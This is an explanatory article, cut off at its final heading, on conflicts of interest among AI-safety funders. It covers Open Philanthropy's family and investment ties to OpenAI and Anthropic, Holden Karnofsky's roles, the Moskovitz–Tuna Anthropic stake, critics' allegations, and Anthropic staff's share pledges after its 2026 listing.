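# Conflicts of interest from AI-safety funders' stakes in AI developers

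## What a conflict of interest is, and how safety funders came to have one

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including catastrophes that would kill very large numbers of people. Governments and companies pay for some of this work. Donations from a fairly small set of rich people and foundations fund much of the rest, along with much of the public argument for rules on AI. Several of the largest donors have financial or family ties to developers of the most capable AI models, mainly Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

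Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic. Good Ventures, his foundation with his wife, Cari Tuna, is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The OpenAI Foundation, a grantmaking nonprofit, controls OpenAI's business and owns part of it. Critics call such ties conflicts of interest, though the term has a more precise meaning than people usually give it in arguments.

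### Duty and interest

The standard account comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have long taken money from drug companies. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson distinguished a professional's primary interest from her secondary interests. The primary interest is whatever her duty requires, such as the health of her patients or the validity of her research. A secondary interest is anything else she might want from the same work, usually money, and there is normally nothing wrong with wanting it. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence her judgement about the primary one.

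The US Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) keeps Thompson's two interests but loosens the link between them, requiring only that the circumstances create a risk of undue influence. An arrangement meets this definition if general experience shows that others like it sometimes distort judgement, even without evidence that it has done so for the particular person involved.

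The primary duty of someone who gives out money for AI safety is to spend it where it will most reduce the danger from AI. The secondary interest is typically the value of a stake in a developer, meaning shares, options or any other claim whose worth rises and falls with the developer's. The Institute also lists career advancement, recognition and favours to friends as secondary interests. Rules concentrate on money because outsiders can count it, and the Institute says explicitly that money does not necessarily corrupt people more than the other interests do.

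A person has a conflict of interest when they have a duty and an interest that could pull against it. The term describes their situation, not their character, so a judge whose brother is on trial has a conflict however fair-minded she is. People who learn that they have a conflict often take offence and reply, many of them sincerely, that they would never let money sway them. That reply misses the point, according to the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the second chapter of the Institute of Medicine's report.

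Outsiders can rarely establish a decision-maker's motives. A decision involves many small judgements, and even a full review of them, which would be slow and intrusive, would probably not reveal what lay behind them. The National Academies argue against relying on people to judge the decision on its merits instead, because most of those it affects cannot do so, those who can may manage it only after the damage has occurred, and many decisions are close calls anyway. The last reason applies rather well to grantmaking. A foundation typically turns down far more proposals than it accepts and says little about why, and a competent officer could give honest grounds for accepting or rejecting most of the proposals in the middle.

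Another reason good motives don't remove a conflict is that a person may be influenced without noticing it, so her sincerity is weak evidence that she hasn't been influenced.

A conflict of interest can exist when nobody was influenced, so its existence does not show that somebody was. Critics of AI-safety funders often confuse three claims that need quite different evidence. A share register or a marriage certificate can establish that a tie exists. Whether the tie looks bad depends on what a reasonable outsider would think on learning of it. Showing that it changed a decision is far harder, because it requires knowing what the funder would have done without it. The OECD's guidelines for public officials (2003) classify a case as misconduct, or even corruption, rather than a conflict of interest once a private interest has in fact compromised an official's work.

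### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

Suppose a grant officer owns shares in an AI developer. While she runs a malaria programme, her conflict of interest is only potential, because none of her decisions affect the company. It becomes actual when she takes over the AI portfolio. The OECD recognises both types and a third, the apparent conflict, where an interest seems able to sway an official but cannot. If the officer sold her shares last year but her colleagues believe she still owns them, they would see an apparent conflict.

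By contrast, Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, sees no need to separate actual from perceived conflicts. In its *Managing conflicts of interest* (2024), the test for both is whether a reasonable person might believe that a conflict is likely in a specific decision, and public bodies must declare and manage both. UKRI's *Conflicts of interests* has a similarly broad definition, and UKRI aims to guard against the perception of impropriety as well as the reality. As a public funder of research, UKRI is closer to an AI-safety grantmaker than a hospital is.

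The National Academies dislike the contrast between actual and perceived conflicts for two reasons. Treating perceived conflicts as the lesser kind suggests that a conflict is not real until somebody has favoured the secondary interest, when by definition it exists whether or not anyone does. A loose notion of appearances also lets the suspicions of uninformed people count as grounds for a charge. Both concerns are fair, and the most workable usage calls a conflict apparent when a tie would lead a reasonable outsider to doubt a judgement, whether or not the tie affects it. Under this usage, most actual conflicts are also apparent once people know of them, and a rumour on social media is not enough to make a conflict apparent.

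Conflicts of interest can also be personal or institutional. The shares in the example belong to one officer, so her conflict is personal. An institutional conflict arises from what the organisation itself owns or depends on. The Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009) also applies the term to senior officials' private holdings, since a dean with shares in a device company can steer appointments and laboratory space in the company's favour. It is clearer to call the dean's conflict personal, even though it can affect the wider institution, and to keep "institutional" for the organisation's own assets and income.

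Institutional conflicts are in some ways harder to deal with than individual ones. A professor's superiors at a university, who gain nothing from her shares, can review her conflict, but the officers who review the university's own conflict may find that their standing depends on its finances. Institutions had also paid less attention to their own conflicts. The Institute of Medicine cites a survey of US medical schools in which only 38 per cent of respondents had a policy covering the school's own financial interests.

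### Four kinds of tie

The simplest financial tie is owning shares. Under MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025), the amount of ownership that counts as significant depends on whether the company is listed on a stock market. For a listed company whose business relates to the researcher's work, a holding is significant above $100,000, or above $5,000 if the company sponsors her research. For an unlisted company, any holding counts. Options and other contingent claims count as well. Including them makes sense for AI developers, whose staff have often held claims they could not yet turn into money.

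Several features of share ownership keep such people tied to the company. Under vesting, an employee earns her promised shares on a schedule, usually over some years, and forfeits the remainder if she leaves early. An unlisted company may arrange an employee share sale, in which staff can sell some of their shares to investors at a set price. After a stock-market listing, insiders may not sell during a period called the lock-up. A person who has decided to get rid of a conflict may therefore have to wait for permission to sell, and in the meantime her wealth rises and falls with the company's value.

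The next tie is a spouse's shares. Couples share houses and retirements, so most rules treat their money as shared too. MIT counts the holdings of a spouse, a domestic partner and dependent children, even when the researcher owns nothing herself, if the holding could reasonably appear related to her job. The National Audit Office also wants public servants to consider the interests of close friends. Applying that strictly would be hard in a field as small as AI safety, where funders, researchers and company staff often know one another.

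Shares may instead belong to a foundation's endowment, the pool of assets that funds its grants. A rise in the share price then makes the foundation richer, but not the people who work there. The foundation can give more, hire more people and have more influence.

Finally, donors may have pledged shares to charity but not yet given them. They still own the shares and can change their minds unless the pledge is legally binding. Many donors take the intermediate step of giving assets to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which they can recommend grants later. They get the tax deduction immediately and can no longer spend the money on themselves. But if the account still holds the developer's shares, the amount they can direct to causes they care about depends on the share price, as does any influence that comes with it.

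### How people worried about AI came to own AI companies

Some people who think AI could be catastrophic own stakes in the companies that build it. One explanation is that they wanted to fund a developer they thought more careful than the others. According to a July 2023 Vox profile of Anthropic, its seven founders had all worked at OpenAI and said they left to build a company that put safety first. One of them, Jared Kaplan, argued that safety research badly needed more experiments on the most advanced models. In the founders' view, people who cared about safety might have to build such models, which takes a great deal of investors' money. A donor who accepted this reasoning could buy shares and see the purchase as part of the same project as her grants. At the time, Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's lead grantmaker on AI governance, held one of Anthropic's four board seats, representing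 the investors from an early funding round.

Vox observed that this case for raising billions could look quite self-serving. Part of Anthropic's answer was a trust that would eventually choose three of the company's five directors. The trustees would receive modest pay and no shares, so that the share price would not bias them. Anthropic thus accepted that ownership can bias even people chosen for their good judgement, but it applied this reasoning to the trustees and not to its staff or investors.

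Some safety funders also acquired stakes through their pay. AI developers, like most technology start-ups, pay their staff partly in shares or options, so people who joined a developer to work on safety acquired a stake in it. When the company's value rose, some of them became rich enough to be donors.

Such donors influence three kinds of decisions. Their grants determine whether research groups, and the evaluators that test developers' models and review their safety practices, can operate at all. Donors also shape research agendas, because researchers drift towards questions that somebody will fund. A donor can support work on making a company's models better behaved, or on whether the company should be building them. Finally, donors fund advocacy to persuade governments to adopt some rules and reject others. The National Academies judge a possible harm partly by how many people a decision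 affects, and by that measure advocacy could do the most harm, since a law applies to everyone.

### An invented foundation

A foundation might have $10 billion, including $4 billion in shares of one developer. An evaluator might ask the foundation for $3 million to investigate that developer.

The evaluator has requested 0.03 per cent of the foundation's assets, but a fall of 0.075 per cent in the share price would cost the foundation as much as the grant. If the investigation had one chance in a hundred of finding something that took 10 per cent off the price, the expected loss would be $4 million, which is more than the evaluator requested. The shares are therefore large enough to matter, though these sums do not show whether they would make the foundation more or less willing to fund the investigation, since a clean report might raise the price.

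The National Academies judge a conflict's severity by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is valuable, the relationship is long and close, and the decision-maker has wide discretion. The possible harm is greater when no one independent holds the decision-maker accountable. Most of these factors apply to the foundation. Two-fifths of its wealth is in one company, it can refuse almost any proposal without giving a reason, and it has no voters or customers to satisfy.

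If the programme officer who handles the request owns no shares, she has no personal conflict, but the foundation still has an institutional one. That conflict also affects her indirectly to some extent, because her budget next year depends on the endowment and her superiors know it. Passing the request to a colleague would not help, because the colleague works for the same foundation.

If her husband works for the developer, she has a personal conflict as well. Under MIT's rules, any shares he owns would count, and so would a salary above $5,000 a year. Apart from the money, the investigation might embarrass his team or damage his career. Passing the file to a colleague would resolve her conflict but not the foundation's.

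In the hardest variant, the foundation has promised all the shares to charity, such as hospitals and malaria programmes, so nobody stands to gain privately. A defender could argue that this is what the National Academies call a conflict of obligation, rather than a conflict of interest. In a conflict of obligation, two duties both have a claim to come first. The Academies' example is a doctor who must either keep the secret of a patient with a contagious disease or protect the person the patient might infect.

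The defender has a point about the trustees who manage the investments, since looking after the value of the assets is part of their job. But the programme officer has to decide only whether the investigation is worth $3 million as a way of reducing danger from AI, and the developer's share price is not evidence about that. For her, the share price is a secondary interest, whatever the money will later buy. The institutional conflict therefore remains despite the promise, and it may be harder to notice because protecting money for sick children doesn't feel like protecting one's own fortune.

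Conflict-of-interest rules exist partly to sustain public confidence, and outsiders could not put much trust in an evaluator whose funding depended on how its findings would affect the developer's share price. That problem remains even though a funder who counts every consequence may be right to count a loss to the hospitals against the grant.

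## Open Philanthropy's family and investment ties to Anthropic

Open Philanthropy's ties to the people who run Anthropic predate the company. In 2017, Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to fund OpenAI, where Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was a researcher.

### The OpenAI grant of 2017

In March of that year, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant, spread evenly over three years, to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory less than two years old. Open Philanthropy "recommended" grants because its staff investigated and chose them, while Good Ventures provided most of the money. Good Ventures also describes the grant on its website.

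The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money, according to its published case for the grant, *OpenAI general support* (2017). Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend.

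The same document ends by disclosing that Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also discloses that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Nobody could own shares in OpenAI in 2017, because it was a nonprofit, so the secondary interests were salaries, careers and loyalty to friends and family. These interests could affect whether Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI, how much it gave and on what terms. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy and was going to take the board seat himself. In its account of the process, Open Philanthropy does not mention him or the two advisors standing aside at any point.

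According to that account, OpenAI first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy then proposed the much broader grant. Its staff visited OpenAI, talked to its leaders and other organisations, and consulted the technical advisors. Open Philanthropy wanted to get close to a laboratory that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It did not say which advisors it meant, but at least two of its technical advisors worked at OpenAI.

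That looks bad, but it is weak evidence that the ties changed the decision, because the advice was right. OpenAI and DeepMind turned out to be two of the most important developers, and an advisor with no connection to either would quite likely have named them too. DeepMind already belonged to Google, so it had little use for a donation.

Other judgements in the case for the grant left more room for influence. Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as highly "value-aligned" with itself, a view that sharing a house could have encouraged. It also listed the existing informal relationships between the two staffs as an advantage, since they would make communication easier. They may well have done so, but conflict-of-interest rules treat such relationships as a risk.

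Open Philanthropy knew the size of the grant would surprise people. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that only studied the risks. It also noted that OpenAI had other funding and would not depend on the grant. But it said its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate, so outsiders could check little more than the outline of its reasoning.

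Many critics of the grant worry less about the engagement than about OpenAI, which they think has made the world more dangerous. One participant in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, had reread messages from 2016 and discussed the grant with Karnofsky, and saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without it. The participant thought it more likely that OpenAI would have turned to investors sooner or that its first donors would have given more. Another participant replied that research at the frontier depends partly on luck and that $30 million buys more attempts.

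This disagreement matters for judging the grant, but not for determining whether it was biased, because a grant can turn out well or badly whether or not the funder was impartial.

The board seat created a second conflict, because a director owes duties to the organisation he governs. Karnofsky served from 2017 to 2021. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) gives Dario Amodei's post at OpenAI as vice-president of research and Daniela Amodei's as vice-president of safety and policy. Both were promoted to those posts during Karnofsky's term. He was on the board to help oversee safety and governance, so he seems to have spent part of his term overseeing work that his partner ran. Critics point out that both promotions came after he joined the board, but they offer no evidence that he influenced either.

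The tie also became financial after OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019 and Daniela Amodei came to own equity in it. By then Open Philanthropy had generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures like the one it attached to the 2017 grant.

The participant who had talked to Karnofsky said only two things about what he achieved as a director: that he kept raising safety and governance with OpenAI's leaders, and that a single director's influence is hard to establish. The second point is fair for boards in general, but it also means that the main benefit Open Philanthropy expected from its $30 million is about as hard to verify as the bias critics suspect.

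### Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic

The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020, and on 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in its first large funding round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. AI Business lists Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, among the other investors. Anthropic did not name Moskovitz among the participants when it announced its next round, led by Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His stake therefore probably dates from 2021, when the company was very small and its shares were cheap.

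Moskovitz already knew people at Anthropic when he invested in it. He later credited Daniela Amodei with luring Karnofsky to San Francisco for the meeting where Moskovitz and Tuna first got to know him, about fourteen years before Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy.

The investment did not go through Open Philanthropy, so the organisation did not acquire the shares. This is one objection to calling the investment a conflict for Open Philanthropy. But Moskovitz and Tuna, one of whom owned part of Anthropic from 2021, had co-founded the organisation and supplied most of the money it gave away. They could decide how much AI safety received in total and, if they wished, which grants to turn down, and those grants could help or hurt Anthropic.

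Open Philanthropy's staff also had ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky's partner held a founder's stake in the company while he was still running Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the grants on AI governance, was on Anthropic's board by 2023. People with an interest in Anthropic, or a duty to it, were therefore involved in both choosing the grants and paying for them.

Because Anthropic raised its money from investors, the conflict mainly concerned grants to others whose work could affect the company, rather than grants to Anthropic itself. These included researchers who might find faults in its models, groups that lobbied for stricter laws, and campaigners who wanted to stop companies like it. If the stake influenced a decision, the most likely sign would be a proposal that Open Philanthropy turned down or never received, and outsiders rarely see those. Critics in these years therefore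 cited the ties themselves rather than a particular grant that went wrong.

### Karnofsky's withdrawal from grantmaking

In 2023 Karnofsky took leave from Open Philanthropy to see whether he could reduce the risks from AI more directly. He first explored safety standards that AI companies might adopt voluntarily and governments might later enforce. Critics asked how he would handle his conflict of interest, since companies benefit from weak voluntary standards that keep governments from regulating them.

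Karnofsky answered that his wife had pledged 80 per cent of her Anthropic equity to charity, though not in a legally binding way, and none of her OpenAI equity. She might pledge more if there were a compelling reason. He often opened meetings by mentioning the conflict, in case the other person did not know about it. He also said that he might limit himself to advice, or conclude that he could not work on standards at all.

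He added that employees of AI companies would also be advising on standards, that their conflict was more direct than his, and that nobody could sensibly exclude them. This is reasonable, but listeners know that an employee speaks for her employer and discount what she says. They are less likely to discount what a philanthropist says unless he discloses his conflict, so his habit of doing so at the start of meetings was useful.

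Karnofsky was chief executive of Open Philanthropy, then co-chief executive and finally director of AI strategy, according to an Open Philanthropy newsletter (2024). He left in April 2024 to become a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy research institute. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) explained that his work no longer involved much grantmaking and that confusion about this had become a serious problem, especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company. He would stay on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for now.

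The move removed most of one conflict of interest. A visiting scholar does not award grants, so researchers who disagreed with him had less reason to fear for their funding. Some of the conflict remained because of his board seat, since directors normally have a say in an organisation's strategy and leadership even if they don't review grant proposals.

One reader of the announcement thought the overall problem had become worse, because Karnofsky would now be trying to influence national policy. The reader guessed that Karnofsky was among the ten or so people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development, and asked whether his wife might sell her stake.

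Karnofsky replied that his wife, Anthropic's president, had no current plan to sell or donate all of her shares, and that the decision was hers. He said the shares carried important voting rights, so giving them all up could affect how Anthropic was governed. He also said that getting rid of them would barely change his conflict, because he would still be married to the company's president and could not claim to be impartial. He concluded that he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away" and that readers would have to decide how to weigh it.

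The point about impartiality is only partly convincing. His wife's position and reputation would still have been at stake after a sale, but his conflict would probably have been much smaller, because a president's salary is small compared with a founder's shares. The size of a secondary interest matters under the National Academies' criteria.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and they closed that day at $97.17 (Marketplace, *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Daniela Amodei held about 241.4 million shares at the end of September, including some stock options, according to the prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the closing price, those are worth about $23.5 billion. If she gives away 80 per cent, she will keep about $4.7 billion.

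The voting-rights argument for keeping the shares has also weakened. Anthropic's founders now hold a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. According to Financial Express, each founder who remains at the company has one vote on how to use it. Amodei could apparently part with most of her ordinary shares and keep her say over the special one. Karnofsky could not have relied on this arrangement when he wrote in 2024.

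He also offered evidence that the money had not swayed him. He had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, and he expected the policies he supported to lower the value of his wife's shares, if they affected it at all. He thought governments would have to regulate AI, and that their rules should almost certainly end up stricter than the companies' own. These statements were awkward for the husband of Anthropic's president to make, so they are some evidence of his independence, but they don't show what he would have argued for without that marriage.

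That comparison is unusually hard to make in his case. He was engaged to Daniela Amodei before he joined OpenAI's board and before Anthropic existed, so there is no earlier period when he worked on AI companies without this conflict.

### Karnofsky at Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025, but the company did not announce it. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported the hire the following month in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, and Anthropic confirmed that he was a "member of technical staff" reporting to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. He worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for managing the risks of its models as they become more powerful.

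Holden Karnofsky's job at Anthropic made his position simpler. When he worked at Open Philanthropy and Carnegie, he was supposed to serve the public, and his wife's Anthropic shares could conflict with that duty. Now he openly works for the company. He may still face a conflict between its safety and its profits, but so does every other employee with shares, and readers of the company's safety policy don't expect it to come from a neutral party.

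Karnofsky had a large influence on that policy. He led the development of the version that Anthropic announced in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Around then he also argued that companies should take more steps that reduce risk without slowing them down. He thought such policies could win support well beyond people already worried about AI. Critics saw motivated reasoning, since this approach suits a company that wants to keep growing. Karnofsky had promoted the same family of policies since before he worked at Anthropic, but his marriage predates that advocacy, so the timing is weak evidence for either side.

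It is unclear whether he kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board after joining Anthropic. A mid-2025 copy of Wikipedia's *Open Philanthropy* still lists him with Moskovitz, Tuna, Alexander Berger and Divesh Makan, apparently as board members. This is weak evidence, and the entry may have been out of date. If it was accurate, an Anthropic employee helped govern the largest funder of AI-safety work outside the companies for at least some months, which is a more serious conflict of interest than any implied by his job title.

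### How much of Anthropic Moskovitz and Tuna gave away

In early 2025, around when Karnofsky changed jobs, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) puts the stake at $500 million and says the vehicle will reinvest the returns.

The $500 million comes from Forbes, as does a later estimate that the couple donated up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic. Both are outsiders' estimates. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, an article from September 2026 that reports both, applies the percentage to the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May 2026:

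0.008 × $965 billion ≈ $7.7 billion

Anthropic's market value at the close of its first day of trading was about $1.75 trillion, according to Marketplace. On that basis:

0.008 × $1,750 billion = $14 billion

The $14 billion is an upper bound. Forbes gave 0.8 per cent as the maximum stake, and Anthropic reduced existing shareholders' percentages when it issued new shares at its listing. The holder may also have sold some shares.

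The older estimate gives a rough idea of how far below the ceiling the true figure could be. A funding round valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025, and 0.8 per cent of that is $480 million. The two Forbes figures therefore agree closely if the shares were worth $500 million when the couple gave them away. But Forbes published the $500 million figure by November 2025, when the company was worth considerably more. If Forbes was already using something like the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, which is a generous assumption, $500 million would be 0.13 per cent of the company and would be worth about $2.3 billion at the first day's close.

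The stake is probably worth between $2 billion and $14 billion if nobody has sold any of it. Even the lower figure is enough money to matter to a foundation.

### Who holds the shares now

The Protos article quotes Moskovitz's reply to his critics: "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." It also reports that Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient Giving. These statements could seem contradictory because people often treat Coefficient Giving as Moskovitz's foundation.

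They are consistent if "our foundation" means Good Ventures, which Moskovitz and Tuna launched in 2011 to give away his Facebook fortune. Good Ventures is legally separate from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is a limited liability company with several affiliated nonprofits, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free* (2025). It researches grants and advises donors, the largest by far being Good Ventures.

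Public records do not show whether Good Ventures holds the Anthropic shares. Protos found that Good Ventures reported $10.1 billion of assets in its latest available tax filing. The foundation named hundreds of listed stocks but grouped its private investments under generic headings, and Anthropic, which was still unlisted, does not appear by name. The shares could be under one of those headings or in another nonprofit. Foundations also file long after the year they report on, so the filing may not cover the transfer. A later filing should be more informative if Good Ventures has the shares and continues to name its listed stocks, because Anthropic is now listed.

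The severity of the conflict depends on who holds the Anthropic shares and how the proceeds are spent. If Good Ventures, the main funder of AI-safety research, holds them and its other assets are still worth about $10 billion, Anthropic makes up between a fifth and three-fifths of its total assets. If a separate vehicle holds the shares and spends the proceeds on, say, global health, the grantmakers who work on AI have less reason to care about Anthropic's share price.

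Moskovitz's claim of "no personal benefit" is a good answer to the accusation that he funds AI safety to enrich himself, but only from early 2025. A US foundation may not use its assets for its donors' private gain, so he cannot spend any rise in the shares' value on himself. For nearly four years before early 2025, he and Tuna seem to have owned the shares themselves, and during that time Open Philanthropy became a dominant funder in the field.

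The transfer also does not remove the institutional conflict, just as the invented foundation still had a conflict after promising its shares to charity. Moskovitz may well want to use any gains only for good, and his giving record suggests that he does.

Berger's point about the legal recipient is also accurate but limited. The shares are not on Coefficient Giving's books. But in 2025 TIME described Tuna as chair of both Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, and the couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* attributes to the organisation. Even programme officers with no shares of their own therefore depend for next year's budget largely on people whose foundation apparently holds some.

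Open Philanthropy's conflict rules do not obviously cover this situation. Its public *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* is about staff and the people close to them, and does not address what the main donor owns. One example in it is a team member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. The remedies range from telling the other approvers to full recusal.

### What the critics have alleged

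The most widely read accusation came in September 2026 from Substack writer Kevin Bass. In a post on X that drew nearly 5 million views, he argued that Moskovitz's Anthropic equity helps fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR, an evaluator of Anthropic's models. He also claimed that the money pays for alarming journalism about AI that raises Anthropic's value, and he called for a congressional investigation. Protos reported these claims but said it had not evaluated whether they were true.

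Bass is right that the same couple are behind both the shares and much of the grant money, but his inference that "equity funds grants" needs more evidence. When he wrote, Anthropic's shares did not trade on any exchange, and a foundation cannot pay a grantee with shares it has not sold. Unless the holder had already found a private buyer, the grants came from the rest of the couple's fortune, most of which came from Facebook. The stake's rising value might still have encouraged the couple to give their other money away faster, but that connection is less direct than the one Bass described.

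After Berger replied that the shares did not go to Coefficient Giving, one commenter objected that Daniela Amodei is married to Coefficient Giving's co-founder. This is true, but it concerns Karnofsky's family rather than the donors' shares, and Karnofsky had given up grantmaking well over two years earlier. The two ties call for different answers, since Berger's reply did not address the marriage and Karnofsky's departure did not affect the shares.

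Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer reported the accusation and disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Unlike most critics, Elmore points to a specific decision that a stake in Anthropic could have changed. A pause would probably hurt Anthropic's share price badly, so one would expect a funder protecting its investment to refuse.

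It is also what one would expect from many funders with no investment. A grantmaker might think that a pause is politically hopeless, that street protests put officials off, or that the money would achieve more elsewhere. Internal documents would help support Elmore's explanation over these, as would a pattern in which Coefficient Giving turned down groups that threatened Anthropic and funded otherwise similar groups that did not, but her accusation as reported includes neither.

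Coefficient Giving has meanwhile been trying to depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna. When it took its new name in November 2025, it began offering free advice to other large donors, who had already given more than $300 million on its recommendation, according to The Independent. Most of that went to global health, so its work on AI probably depends on the couple even more than its total budget does. Semafor describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main vehicles for the fortunes that the AI listings create. If so, much of the new money will come from other Anthropic shareholders and will dilute the conflict less than money from donors with no stake in the company would.

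## Anthropic's founders, employees and early investors as donors

Anthropic's founders and employees have pledged far more to charity than Moskovitz and Tuna have given so far, and the company has also set aside a large block of its own shares. Most of this wealth is still Anthropic stock. Until it is sold, the amount that the people who will choose the grants can give depends on how well the company does.

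### What the promises are worth

Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, and raised a record $81.3 billion (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting options and similar claims as shares. The share price then moved by more than $30 within three trading days and closed at $87.64 on 23 November.

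Anthropic's seven founders own about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), and have pledged 80 per cent of them. Employees have also pledged some of their shares, and the company adds matching shares. Anthropic said in its S-1, the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator, that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September, according to *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, UA.News' summary of TechCrunch reporting. TechCrunch estimated the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the matches at $53 billion, based on a share price of about $95, which implies that employees have pledged roughly 240 million shares. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares into a new Public Benefit Fund.

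| | Shares | Value at $87.64 | Who chooses the recipients | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 1,350 million | $118 billion | Each founder | Voluntary and revocable |
| Employees' pledges | About 240 million (estimate) | $21 billion | Each employee | Depends on employees carrying them out |
| Company matches | Over 550 million | $48 billion | Presumably the employee whose gift Anthropic matches | Anthropic owes the match if the employee gives |
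| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $74 billion | Anthropic | Shares contributed, but to an entity Anthropic owns |

Together these come to about 3 billion shares, worth about $260 billion. Press totals are often much lower because they leave out the founders. TechCrunch's total of $156 billion excludes them, and Canelakes lowered that figure to $144 billion just by using the later share price.

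These figures represent promised giving, not money that charities have received. With 3 billion shares involved, each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the promised giving by about $3 billion. The $30 swing in the first three days was worth about $90 billion on paper. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

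The same report mentions a widely read May 2026 estimate by Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, that the valuations of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. That is about 6 per cent of the $617 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025. The increase would be modest for charity as a whole but could be large for AI safety, which receives a very small share of donations.

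### From a pledge to a grant

Anthropic employees can choose to pledge some of their shares to causes they pick themselves. About half the staff have done so, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. These pledges are still only promises of stock, and TechCrunch's estimates assume that employees will keep them.

Anthropic then owes her a match of three shares for each one she gives, the rate for longer-serving employees. Newer employees get a one-for-one match. Her 10,000 shares bring 30,000 more, for a total of about $3.5 million at $87.64 a share. A recent hire who pledged the same number would direct about $1.75 million. The company issues new stock for the match, so it spends no cash. Its other shareholders bear the cost, and Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the match appears in the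 accounts as a non-cash expense.

The matching shares are Class N stock, which has the same claim on the company's value as ordinary shares but no votes. It turns into ordinary stock when the holder sells it. But according to a close reading of the S-1 in the newsletter thezvi, employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes on certain matters, almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity. The engineer's pledge therefore gives her more say in how Anthropic is run, even though it reduces her financial interest in the company, or will when she carries it out.

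Most holders of Anthropic shares are under a lock-up of up to 180 days, which would end on 17 May 2027, or sooner if the company's first-quarter results trigger an early release. For many employees the lock-up covers gifts as well as sales, so they may not be able to donate their shares yet. Some have had earlier chances to raise cash. In 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, to a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In February 2026 it opened a second sale, of up to $6 billion in total.

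When the lock-up ends, she can give the shares directly to a charity or put them in a donor-advised fund. Anthropic works with several providers of these funds, including Daffy. Giving the shares commits her, because she cannot take them back. The organisation that runs the fund can then sell the stock, after which the charitable money no longer depends on Anthropic.

The last step is the grant, which the account provider formally decides, though providers nearly always follow the donor's recommendation. No law requires a donor-advised fund to pay out a minimum each year, so the engineer could complete every earlier step in 2027 and still have given nothing to a working charity by 2035.

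Her conflict of interest shrinks but does not disappear. Even after the sale, she probably still has a salary from Anthropic and shares she never pledged, so she is not a disinterested judge of a proposal to investigate her employer.

### The founders
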